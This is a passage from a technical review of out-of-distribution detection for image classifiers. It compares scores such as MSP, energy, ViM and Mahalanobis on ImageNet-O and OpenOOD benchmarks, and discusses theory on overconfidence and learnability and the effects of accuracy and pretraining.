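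ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α, which makes it similar in size to a typical top logit. This gives a "virtual logit" for an additional class that stands for everything unfamiliar. The softmax probability of this class then measures how strange the image is. With the sign reversed, that ranks images in the same order as

ViM(x) = energy score(x) − α‖r(x)‖

Suppose the image with logits (9, 8, 1) has a virtual logit of 10 and the one with logits (5, 0, 0) has a virtual logit of 3. Their ViM scores are −0.69 and 2.01, and the additional class receives 67% of the probability for the first image and 12% for the second. The energy score is higher for the first image, but the ViM score is higher for the second because the first has a large residual.

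ReAct adjusts an image's features before a detection score is computed. Its inventors observed that unfamiliar images can produce abnormally high values in a few features, which raise the logits. ReAct replaces every value above a threshold c with c, recomputes the logits and usually applies the energy score to them. With a threshold of 2, the features (0.5, 0.8, 6) become (0.5, 0.8, 2). If the third feature has a weight of 1.5 for some class, its contribution to that class's logit falls from 9 to 3.

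Zhu and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind ReAct because they found an unfamiliar dataset whose features varied less than those of the familiar images. Their method, BATS, limits both unusually low and unusually high values by keeping each feature within λ standard deviations of its mean. Many convolutional networks already store the statistics this requires. A small λ makes the scores of familiar images more consistent, but it also distorts the features and can remove the difference the detector uses to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

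### Results on ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three alternatives to MSP on their 200-class test, where chance AUPR is 16.7%. MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP overall across more than ten networks. It lowered AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121, though it raised it from 20.5% to 20.6% for the largest ResNeXt-101. The other two methods required extra training. A ResNet with an extra output trained to estimate its own confidence scored 14.3%, about two points below MSP. A ResNet-50 also trained to recognise how an image had been rotated scored 16.2%, the same as MSP.

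Wang and colleagues measured how far an image's features were from the training data, which none of these methods did. They used all 1,000 classes and obtained much better results. The table gives AUROC for two networks. BiT is a modified ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet-1K, and ViT is a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Of the two scores not yet described, KL Matching compares all of an image's probabilities with the average probabilities for each class, and Residual is the residual part of ViM on its own.

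| Score | BiT, OpenImage-O | BiT, ImageNet-O | ViT, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.2% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| MaxLogit | 85.7% | 63.0% | 89.9% |
| Energy | 84.8% | 63.6% | 90.5% |
| ODIN | 85.6% | 63.0% | 89.9% |
| KL Matching | 89.0% | 65.7% | 84.1% |
| ReAct with energy | 88.9% | 67.1% | 90.7% |
| Residual | 80.6% | 81.6% | 88.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 83.9% | 92.6% |

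With BiT, MSP had an FPR95 of 96.9% on ImageNet-O, slightly worse than random guessing. ViM reduced this to 61.5%, a large improvement, but still accepted most of the photographs. With ViT, the figures were 64.9% for MSP and 36.8% for ViM. ViT's better results are hard to interpret because the ImageNet-O photographs come from ImageNet-21K.

### The advantage of not resembling MSP

Selecting the ImageNet-O photographs by a ResNet-50's MSP biased the test in favour of scores that differ from MSP. Suppose two images with logits (9, 8, 1) and (5, 0, 0) both show unlisted objects, and a researcher keeps only images with an MSP above 0.9. The researcher keeps (5, 0, 0) and discards (9, 8, 1), but MaxLogit and energy would be more likely to fail on the discarded image. Filtering by MSP thus removes some of the images that are hardest for other scores and keeps only images that are hard for MSP.

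The size of this bias depends on how closely a score is related to MSP. The BiT results allow a rough estimate, because nobody selected the OpenImage-O photographs for a high MSP. MSP's AUROC was 27 points lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O. The drop was 21 to 23 points for ReAct and for the other scores based on probabilities or logits. Mahalanobis dropped 3 points, and Residual rose 1.

The residuals had nearly the same average length in both sets, 5.04 for OpenImage-O and 5.16 for ImageNet-O. Filtering by a ResNet-50's confidence appears to have selected images that mislead BiT's output but look no more familiar in this part of its features. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets also show different subjects. But the same pattern appears more weakly with ViT, where MSP lost 11 points and Residual, Mahalanobis and ViM each lost about 5.

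The results on ImageNet-O exaggerate the advantage of feature-based scores. With BiT on OpenImage-O, MSP was better than Residual and Mahalanobis. ViM's advantage is more convincing because it was also the best score for BiT on OpenImage-O, by two and a half points.

Even so, the feature-based results show that a ResNet-like network can confidently label a photograph of an object outside its label set while its features still contain evidence that something is unusual. The near-chance results in the original paper are therefore largely failures of the output scores.

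MaxLogit and energy have no consistent advantage over MSP. They scored about six points higher than MSP on BiT, but for a ResNet-50d, Wang and colleagues found that energy had an AUROC of 54.0% on ImageNet-O, compared with 56.1% for MSP. This fits the earlier finding that MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP on most networks. A photograph with a high top probability usually has a high top logit too, so these scores share many of MSP's mistakes.

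### Other tests on ImageNet-O

Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, report a much better result for ODIN, a score based on the classifier's output. They tested it on several networks with different temperatures and strengths of pixel change. The best AUROC was 82.2%, for a ResNet-152 with a temperature of 100, compared with 63.0% for ODIN with BiT in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

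The difference may come largely from tuning. Srivastava and colleagues chose the settings by their performance on ImageNet-O itself, which developers of a real system could not do because they would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues had left ODIN out of their tests for this reason. The best settings also depended on the measure. The highest AUPR, 60.3%, came from a VGG-16 with a temperature of 1,000, and the lowest FPR95, 76.9%, came from a ResNeXt-101 with no pixel change. This FPR95 counts the unfamiliar images as positives, so it is not comparable with the FPR95 values above.

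The same study reports an AUROC of 70.4% for an energy-based detector. This is not comparable with the energy results above because the network learned from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, and its training included some ImageNet-O photographs as examples of what to reject. Srivastava and colleagues omitted the Mahalanobis distance because it would have required processing the whole ImageNet training set.

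Clipping the features can improve detection on ImageNet-O a little, but it can also make it worse. Zhu and colleagues report that BATS raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 56.7% to 64.5%. With BiT, ReAct raised the AUROC of the energy score from 63.6% to 67.1%. With RepVGG, another convolutional network, ReAct reduced it from 63.4% to 48.8%, which is below chance. ViM reached 76.9% on the same network.

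Liang and colleagues tested LogitGap on ImageNet-O with CLIP, a model that matches photographs to written class names. LogitGap accepted 72.4% of the photographs, compared with 75.9% for the top softmax probability, 77.2% for MaxLogit and 81.6% for energy. Energy was the worst of the four, although it had beaten the top softmax probability on both BiT and ViT. CLIP was trained differently and on different images from the ResNet-50 used to filter the photographs, so the filtering probably put CLIP's top softmax probability at less of a disadvantage.

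The AUPR figures in the same tests are high, between 98.7% and 99.0%, but apparently with the familiar images counted as positives. If the researchers used all 50,000 validation images and the 2,000 from ImageNet-O, uninformative scores would already give an AUPR of 96.2%.

### Rankings on near-OOD and far-OOD images

A score that works well on one kind of unfamiliar image may do poorly on another. With BiT, Residual had an AUROC of 97.7% on texture photographs, the second highest of the nine scores. Its AUROC on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, was 76.8%, the lowest of the nine. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling similar species apart requires information about particular classes, which Residual does not use. The iNaturalist images also had the smallest residuals of the four test sets.

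OpenOOD provides shared code and test sets to make such comparisons more systematic. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets in version 1.5 are SSB-hard, which contains ImageNet-21K classes similar to those in ImageNet-1K, and NINCO, whose images researchers checked individually. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Neither group includes ImageNet-O.

Müller and Hein tested 44 networks on these five sets. The table shows two of these networks, both trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K. Each figure is the share of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95), averaged across the near-OOD or far-OOD sets from the results they report for each set.

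| Score | SwinV2-B, near | SwinV2-B, far | ConvNeXtV2-B, near | ConvNeXtV2-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.0% | 35.1% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| MaxLogit | 45.6% | 28.4% | 41.5% | 20.7% |
| Energy | 43.1% | 30.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% |
| ReAct with energy | 42.0% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.8% | 20.2% | 50.0% | 18.6% |
| ViM | 63.1% | 17.5% | 37.3% | 12.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.8% | 22.7% | 42.1% | 13.7% |
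| Relative Mahalanobis | 61.1% | 20.8% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 46.7% | 13.3% | 34.7% | 11.9% |

For SwinV2-B, the detection scores ranked very differently on far-OOD and near-OOD images. On the far-OOD sets, MSP was the worst score and ViM was second best. On the near-OOD sets, the energy score with ReAct was best, and MSP was better than ViM, nearest neighbours and both older Mahalanobis scores. Normalising the features removed much of the Mahalanobis score's weakness on near-OOD images but left it slightly worse than energy.

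The rankings for ConvNeXtV2-B were much more stable, with Mahalanobis++ best and ViM second best on both kinds of image. Whether a ranking carries over therefore depends on the network as well as the images. The near-OOD results also call for some caution, because both networks' earlier training included the SSB-hard classes.

On small images, detection scores can rank almost identically across different groups of test sets. Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested ten post-hoc scores on two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets from OpenOOD. The ten scores ranked in the same order on the near-OOD average as on the far-OOD average. LogitGap was the best, accepting 44.5% of near-OOD and 30.1% of far-OOD images. MSP was third, with 48.2% and 31.7%, well ahead of energy, with 61.3% and 41.7%. Results on a single set could still be misleading, since ODIN had the highest AUROC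 of the ten on handwritten digits but was second to last in both averages.

### Differences between networks and implementations

Across the 44 networks and five test sets, Mahalanobis++ accepted 34.9% of unfamiliar images on average. The figures were 41.8% for relative Mahalanobis, 41.9% for ViM, 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis score, 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 49.0% for MaxLogit, 52.7% for MSP and 53.0% for energy. On 30 of the networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the scores tested. This is the broadest evidence here for any single score, though it comes from the score's inventors. Müller and Hein note that most of the OpenOOD test sets contain some images of familiar objects.

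An average over many networks can hide large differences between them. Zhu and colleagues found that, with a standard ResNet-50, ReAct reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted by the energy score from 58.2% to 32.2%, averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes. Müller and Hein tested a network with the same architecture but a higher classification accuracy, 80.9% compared with about 75%. There, energy accepted 95.9% of unfamiliar images and ReAct accepted 99.4%, so both were useless. The two studies used different test sets, but MSP's results differed far less between them, at 63.2% and 72.0%. Energy and ReAct most likely did worse on the second network because it was trained differently.

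Papers can also use one name for different calculations. The original Mahalanobis detector combined features from several layers of the network, whereas most researchers now use only the last layer before the logits. Wang and colleagues tried both versions on BiT. The average AUROC over their four test sets was 86.6% with the last layer alone and 56% with earlier layers included, compared with 77.3% for MSP. Before concluding that a Mahalanobis score works or fails on a network, a reader needs to know which layers the researchers used and whether they normalised the features.

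## Theory: why a classifier can be confident about what it has never seen

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to label images of its training classes correctly, but does not directly constrain its output for any other image. Theoretical work on OOD detection concerns what a network does with these other images, and whether any method that learns only from familiar images could reliably detect unfamiliar ones.

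### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks, including ResNet-50, assigns a probability close to 1 to one class for nearly any input far enough from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

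Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as the same units are outputting zero, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within region l the logits are

f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ

The matrix Vˡ has one row for each class. The theorem requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Under this condition, for almost any input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

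The condition is weak because two identical rows would mean that two classes' logits differ by a constant throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

The proof follows a straight line from the origin through x and outwards. There are finitely many regions, and a line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so beyond some point the line stays in a single region. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate along the line. One class almost always has a higher rate than all the others, so its lead over them grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1.

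Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5 times the distance r from the origin. The confidence is then

1 / [1 + exp(−0.5r)]

The confidence is 0.5 at the origin, 0.731 at distance 2 and 0.993 at distance 10. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the effect farther from the origin. At a temperature of 1,000, the confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 10,000.

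Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique based on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. The theorem does not prove this, because it concerns only the differences between logits. If the two logits in the example are −2r and −2.5r, the confidence at distance 10 is still 0.993, but the top logit is −20, so MaxLogit would probably flag the input. MaxLogit would fail if the top logit rose with distance.

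Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, computes its logits from the input's distances to stored training examples, and each example's contribution shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of K classes receives a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. Multiplying a photograph's pixel values by a large number soon turns most of it white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, but they show that the same construction can still produce confident mistakes. They multiplied random noise by larger and larger numbers until a network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1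 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the values back into the valid range for images, the digit network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the results, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

ImageNet-O photographs come from the same larger collection as the training images and are much closer to the training data than scaled-up noise is. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that confidence on remote inputs and confidence on nearby ones are largely separate problems. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence to noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The average top probability on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs of other classes, it stayed at 76.4%. On photographs of house numbers, which are less similar, it fell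 from 80% to 26.3%.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Inside a network, photographs of new classes also differ from the theorem's remote inputs. Several research groups have found that their feature vectors tend to be shorter than those of familiar photographs and to lie nearer the centre of the feature space. One proposed explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that MaxLogit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

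Suppose a classifier has learned features for fur, wheels and feathers, and is given a photograph of a teapot. None of these features is strongly active, so every logit is low and MaxLogit flags the photograph. The classifier has no feature for spouts because distinguishing its training classes didn't require one.

The researchers who proposed the hypothesis began by counting active features, meaning those with values above 1. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those six classes had about ten active features, while images from the other four had about six.

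They then tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and blurred the object in each photograph while leaving the background sharp. If blurring the object lowered a feature's value, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. Next, they took 857 photographs of seven new kinds of object, such as cats and sofas, and compared each feature's contribution to the top logit with its average contribution for the predicted class.

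In the photograph with the lowest top logit, the total shortfall was about 7.5. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of this. Features that respond to the object and count against the class accounted for only 0.13, although one would expect a large contribution from them if the classifier had detected something new. Across all 857 photographs, the features in favour of the class accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

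The same researchers also tested predictions of the hypothesis. Hiding a familiar object should make it look new, because its features disappear. When they blurred the familiar objects, MaxLogit's AUROC for separating them from new ones fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Training on additional classes should help, because the network then learns more informative features. With ten familiar classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 other classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the new objects still activated fewer features than the familiar ones.

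Another prediction was that MaxLogit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which is not limited to the features that matter for a particular class. With 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as familiar and 1,000 relatively dissimilar classes as new, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 81.8% and Mahalanobis had 63.5%. This result does not hold in general, since Mahalanobis beat MaxLogit in Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-O. Mahalanobis may have done badly in the familiarity experiments partly because new objects had short feature vectors, which can make the distance misleadingly small.

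The hypothesis predicts that a classifier will confidently mislabel an unlisted object that shares features with a listed one. A T. rex may activate many of the features that the classifier learned from pictures of the triceratops, so the logit for triceratops stays high. If the network has no features for what distinguishes a T. rex, those differences do little to lower that logit. The blurring experiment included such cases. The new objects with the highest top logits activated the features in favour of the predicted class more than familiar objects did on average.

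*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident confusion between a new class and a very similar known one. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) also points out that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features that the network represents poorly. Similarly, a detector would miss an unknown machine photographed next to a dog, because the dog activates all the usual features of its class. Under the definition used here, the photograph is in-distribution, but a driver-assistance system might still need to detect the machine.

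The hypothesis fits ImageNet-O fairly well, since photographs that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence probably contain many features of some listed class. It is less informative about things without an obvious lookalike, such as verdigris, a green crust. Verdigris must activate some class's features to be mislabelled, but the hypothesis gives no way to predict which class, or which unlisted objects will cause such mistakes.

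### When detection is learnable

The familiarity hypothesis describes existing detectors, so a better method might not share their limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm that trains only on familiar images can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

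Under one definition based on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, out-of-distribution detection is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers allows as the number of training images grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration.

The classifiers in this theory can answer "unknown" as well as name a class. Let R_in(h) be the error of classifier h on familiar images, R_out(h) its error on unfamiliar images, and α the share of unfamiliar images it will encounter. Detection is learnable only if, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

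min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

where R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h), and each minimum is over all classifiers h in the family (strictly speaking, it is an infimum). The left side is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve. The right side is the total error if one classifier could handle the familiar images and a different one the unfamiliar images. The two are equal only if a single classifier can do both jobs without a trade-off.

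Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data creates such a trade-off. Suppose 20% of the familiar images and 20% of the unfamiliar ones are indistinguishable, and everything else is easy. A classifier that accepts and correctly labels every familiar image has an R_in of 0, and one that rejects everything has an R_out of 0, so the right side is 0. But a single classifier must either accept the indistinguishable images, which adds 0.2α to its error, or reject them, which adds 0.2(1 − α). If half the images are unfamiliar, its error is at least 10%, so the condition fails.

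More training images would not show whether to accept or reject indistinguishable familiar and unfamiliar images. The better choice depends on α, the fraction of images the classifier will face that are unfamiliar, and the training images contain no information about α. If 10% of images are unfamiliar, accepting the indistinguishable ones gives an error of 2% and rejecting them gives 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting them gives 18% and rejecting them gives 2%.

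Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though it does not depend on α. Different kinds of unfamiliar image can overlap with different parts of the familiar data, so the best ranking for one kind may not be the best for another. If the unfamiliar images can come from any distribution, detection is not learnable by either measure, except for trivial families of classifiers.

Removing the overlap is not always enough to make detection learnable. Learning theorists often measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible. But Fang and colleagues prove that it makes detection unlearnable if every input could in principle be flagged and the classifiers can accept infinitely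 many inputs. Roughly, unfamiliar images could lie in any gap between the familiar ones, and a family with limited flexibility cannot draw every boundary that might be needed.

For fully connected networks and data without overlap, however, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition only technically, because so many are possible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, usually with 256 levels each, which allows 256 to the power of 150,528 images. Fang and colleagues also show that, when there is only one familiar class, detection is learnable only if the family of classifiers includes almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

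A more practical result concerns a finite number of familiar distributions, such as the few datasets a developer has. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single classifier can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on the familiar images and on every possible unfamiliar distribution at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that this can happen when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both class and style, as far-OOD images do, but they do not expect any algorithm to work in all cases.

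Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that existing theory is "highly pessimistic" about OOD detection, which works reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, meaning that an algorithm must improve at a rate that holds for every case. Non-uniform learnability allows the number of training images needed to vary from case to case. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive under this weaker requirement. But the weaker guarantee is less useful to a developer, who may not know how many images a particular case needs.

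How much of this applies to ImageNet-O depends on whether overlap means overlap between images or between a network's features. A clear photograph of a T. rex is not also a photograph of a triceratops, so the images need not overlap. But a network may compute almost the same features for both, and a detector that uses those features would face the trade-off described above.

### Unusual features, uncertain labels and unknown classes

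*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that improving the scores cannot solve the problem. Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which listed label to choose. Neither measures whether the image shows an unknown class. The scores can therefore flag a familiar object that looks unusual or has several plausible labels, and miss an unknown object that has ordinary features and a confident label.

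In a small demonstration, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because training had never required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using features from both, which no real detector could do in advance. They treated its performance as a rough upper limit for feature-based scores. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, a test set intended to change the classes but not the style of the photographs. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, which had trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC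 was more than five points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear method might separate some of the remaining images.

They also found a large gap between this limit and the best of six ordinary scores, and irrelevant features caused much of it. When they used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. This is an example of the difficulty in Fang and colleagues' theory, because the best detector depends on unfamiliar images that the developer has not seen.

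Li and colleagues tested scores based on logits on ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had accepted more than one label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, for example, has several correct labels, so a classifier should be uncertain about it even though everything in it is familiar. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

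The opposite failure occurred with pictures of striped surfaces from the Textures set. The scores did about as well as chance because the classifier was as confident on these pictures as on familiar images. Some of them may show listed objects, such as zebras, which would justify the confidence. But the problem extends beyond stripes. Across 14 networks and several test sets, scores based on the logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar on average.

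Li and colleagues extend the argument to methods that try to measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, for example by combining several networks. This uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, even though the number of unknown classes in the world stays the same. In their experiment with three classes, detection became worse as they added training images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

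Knowing how common each kind of familiar image is also isn't enough. Suppose a single measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for familiar images and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally rare among familiar images, so a score based only on that rarity would treat them alike. But 3 is about 55 times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times as common among familiar images.

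Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution, but this is difficult because it requires some assumption about the unfamiliar images. One option is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but they found that this works only when the examples in that class resemble what the classifier will later encounter. When the examples were cups and skyscrapers, a network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its listed classes.

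Li and colleagues accept that existing scores sometimes perform reasonably well on standard tests and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. One could reply that an indirect measure is good enough if it is usually right. "The Familiarity Hypothesis" similarly describes MaxLogit as measuring a side effect of novelty, yet MaxLogit was the best of four scores in four of the paper's five tests.

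Müller and Hein's comparisons support this reply better for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones. Even the best detection score for ConvNeXtV2-B accepted more than a third of the near-OOD images as in-distribution.

Whether flagging an ambiguous image of a familiar class is a mistake also depends on the system's purpose. If a person reviews flagged images, a photograph with several plausible labels may deserve a second look. This does not help with an unlisted object that receives a confident label. Its features may still distinguish it from familiar classes, as they did for many ImageNet-O photographs with Residual and ViM, but a developer would have to know in advance which features to use.

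## Training experiments: accuracy, pretraining and added outliers

Post-hoc detection scores use a trained classifier without changing it. Changing how the classifier is trained might make unlisted classes easier to detect, because training determines which features it learns. Researchers have tried raising accuracy on the known classes, pretraining on a larger set of images, and training the classifier on examples it should reject.

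### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar classes, even though a very accurate classifier might have adapted so closely to its own classes that it handled everything else badly. They trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in several standard datasets, held back the rest, and used AUROC to measure how well the network told the two groups apart. Across the datasets and three training methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

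They then tested existing ImageNet classifiers on two sets of 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes, chosen by their distance from the ImageNet-1K classes in WordNet's hierarchy. The correlation was 0.88 for the closer classes, which later became SSB-hard, and 0.63 for the more distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

Better ordinary training also improved detection. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the published AUROC for MSP was 57.7%. Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, altered the training images more heavily and used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%. MSP's AUROC rose to 82.7%, and MaxLogit reached 83.0%. When they applied the same training changes to a leading specialised method, its average over six tests differed from MaxLogit's by only 0.03 points. Much of the apparent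 advantage of specialised methods may therefore have come from better general training.

Their theoretical explanation is based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. With unlimited data, the usual training loss produces a calibrated classifier, so a more accurate classifier should be better at giving low probabilities to answers that are likely to be wrong. But calibration concerns images of the known classes, so the argument has to assume that this improvement also applies to images of unknown classes.

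A simpler explanation comes from Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They measured separately how well scores distinguish unfamiliar images from known images that the classifier labels correctly, and from known images that it labels wrongly. For a classifier with accuracy a, the overall result is a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

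Suppose the AUROC is 90% for correctly labelled images and 50%, or chance, for wrongly labelled ones. The overall AUROC is then 78% at an accuracy of 70%, and 86% at an accuracy of 90%. Detection improves because the model makes fewer mistakes, even though the score still separates mistakes from unfamiliar objects no better than chance.

MSP behaves much like this. Across 396 classifiers, its median AUROC for separating misclassified images of known classes from images of unfamiliar classes was about 50%, and the classifier's accuracy had little or no effect on this figure.

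The link between accuracy and detection also depends on the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested many ImageNet classifiers on their NINCO photographs. With MSP, the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. When they instead used the best score for each classifier, the linear relation disappeared, and all the classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K performed about equally well. In all but one case, the best score used the network's features directly. A more accurate network can also do much worse with a particular score, as the more accurate ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested did with energy.

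Higher accuracy still goes with better detection on at least one test. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k, their own set of very difficult images, and report each classifier's result with the best of 21 scores. Among the twelve classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K, the more accurate ones tended to accept fewer of the unfamiliar images, with a correlation of about −0.83. The least accurate, EfficientNet-B0, accepted 82.9% of them, while the much more accurate EfficientNet-B7 accepted 74.5%. Even the most accurate of the twelve accepted about three quarters of the images.

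### Pretraining on larger collections

Many modern classifiers first learn from a larger collection of images (pretraining) and then adapt to the ImageNet-1K classes (fine-tuning). Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight classifiers on ImageNet-O and NINCO. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95), again using the best of 21 scores for each classifier and test set.

| Classifier | Training before ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-O | NINCO |
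|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.2% | 59.4% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 32.8% | 26.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 31.9% | 24.2% |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M, without labels | 30.6% | 29.3% |
| DINOv3-7B | LVD-1689M, without labels | 30.6% | 18.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| EVA02-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K | 18.0% | 16.9% |

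Self-supervised training uses images without class labels, for example by hiding part of a picture and having the network fill it in. For the two DINO models, the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer, called a linear probe, on ImageNet-1K.

The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each score by its result on the same test. But some ImageNet-O photographs contain known objects, which pushes the figures up. EVA02-L accepted 18.0% of the full set, compared with 12.3% of 309 photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found free of such objects.

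Pretraining does not always help. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on scenes from Places365 before fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K. The model's AUPR on ImageNet-O was 14.9%, compared with 16.2% without pretraining and 16.7% for chance. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead raised the AUPR to 21.9%.

The type of pretraining affects detection even among highly accurate classifiers. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images and four Transformers with CLIP pretraining were among the most accurate classifiers but surprisingly poor at detection. A BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21K was only 82% accurate but, with ViM as its score, detected unfamiliar images clearly better than every classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K.

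### The ImageNet-21K leak

AUPR rose from 16.2% to 21.9% with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave this rise less weight because the classifier may already have learned from the ImageNet-O photographs with their correct labels.

Even with this overlap, the test was still hard, and the AUPR was only 21.9%. A classifier that kept all its ImageNet-21K classes could label a photograph "verdigris". Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K normally replaces the final layer with one that has only the 1,000 classes, so the classifier can no longer give that label. The network may still have features it learned for verdigris, and a feature-based score could use them.

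Pretraining could help because the network was pretrained on the test photographs, or because it learned about the same classes from other photographs. Learning about those classes can also help in practice, since a network that has learned to recognise more kinds of object may be better at detecting objects outside the set of classes it chooses from. But it would still weaken ImageNet-O as a test of classes that nobody anticipated.

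NINCO partly tests the first explanation, because only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K. If ViT-B did well on ImageNet-O mainly because it was pretrained on the test photographs, much of its advantage should disappear on NINCO. ViT-B accepted 37 percentage points fewer photographs than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, and 35 fewer on NINCO. Choosing ImageNet-O's photographs by a ResNet-50's mistakes probably widened the first gap, so the photographs' presence in ImageNet-21K seems to explain little of ViT-B's advantage.

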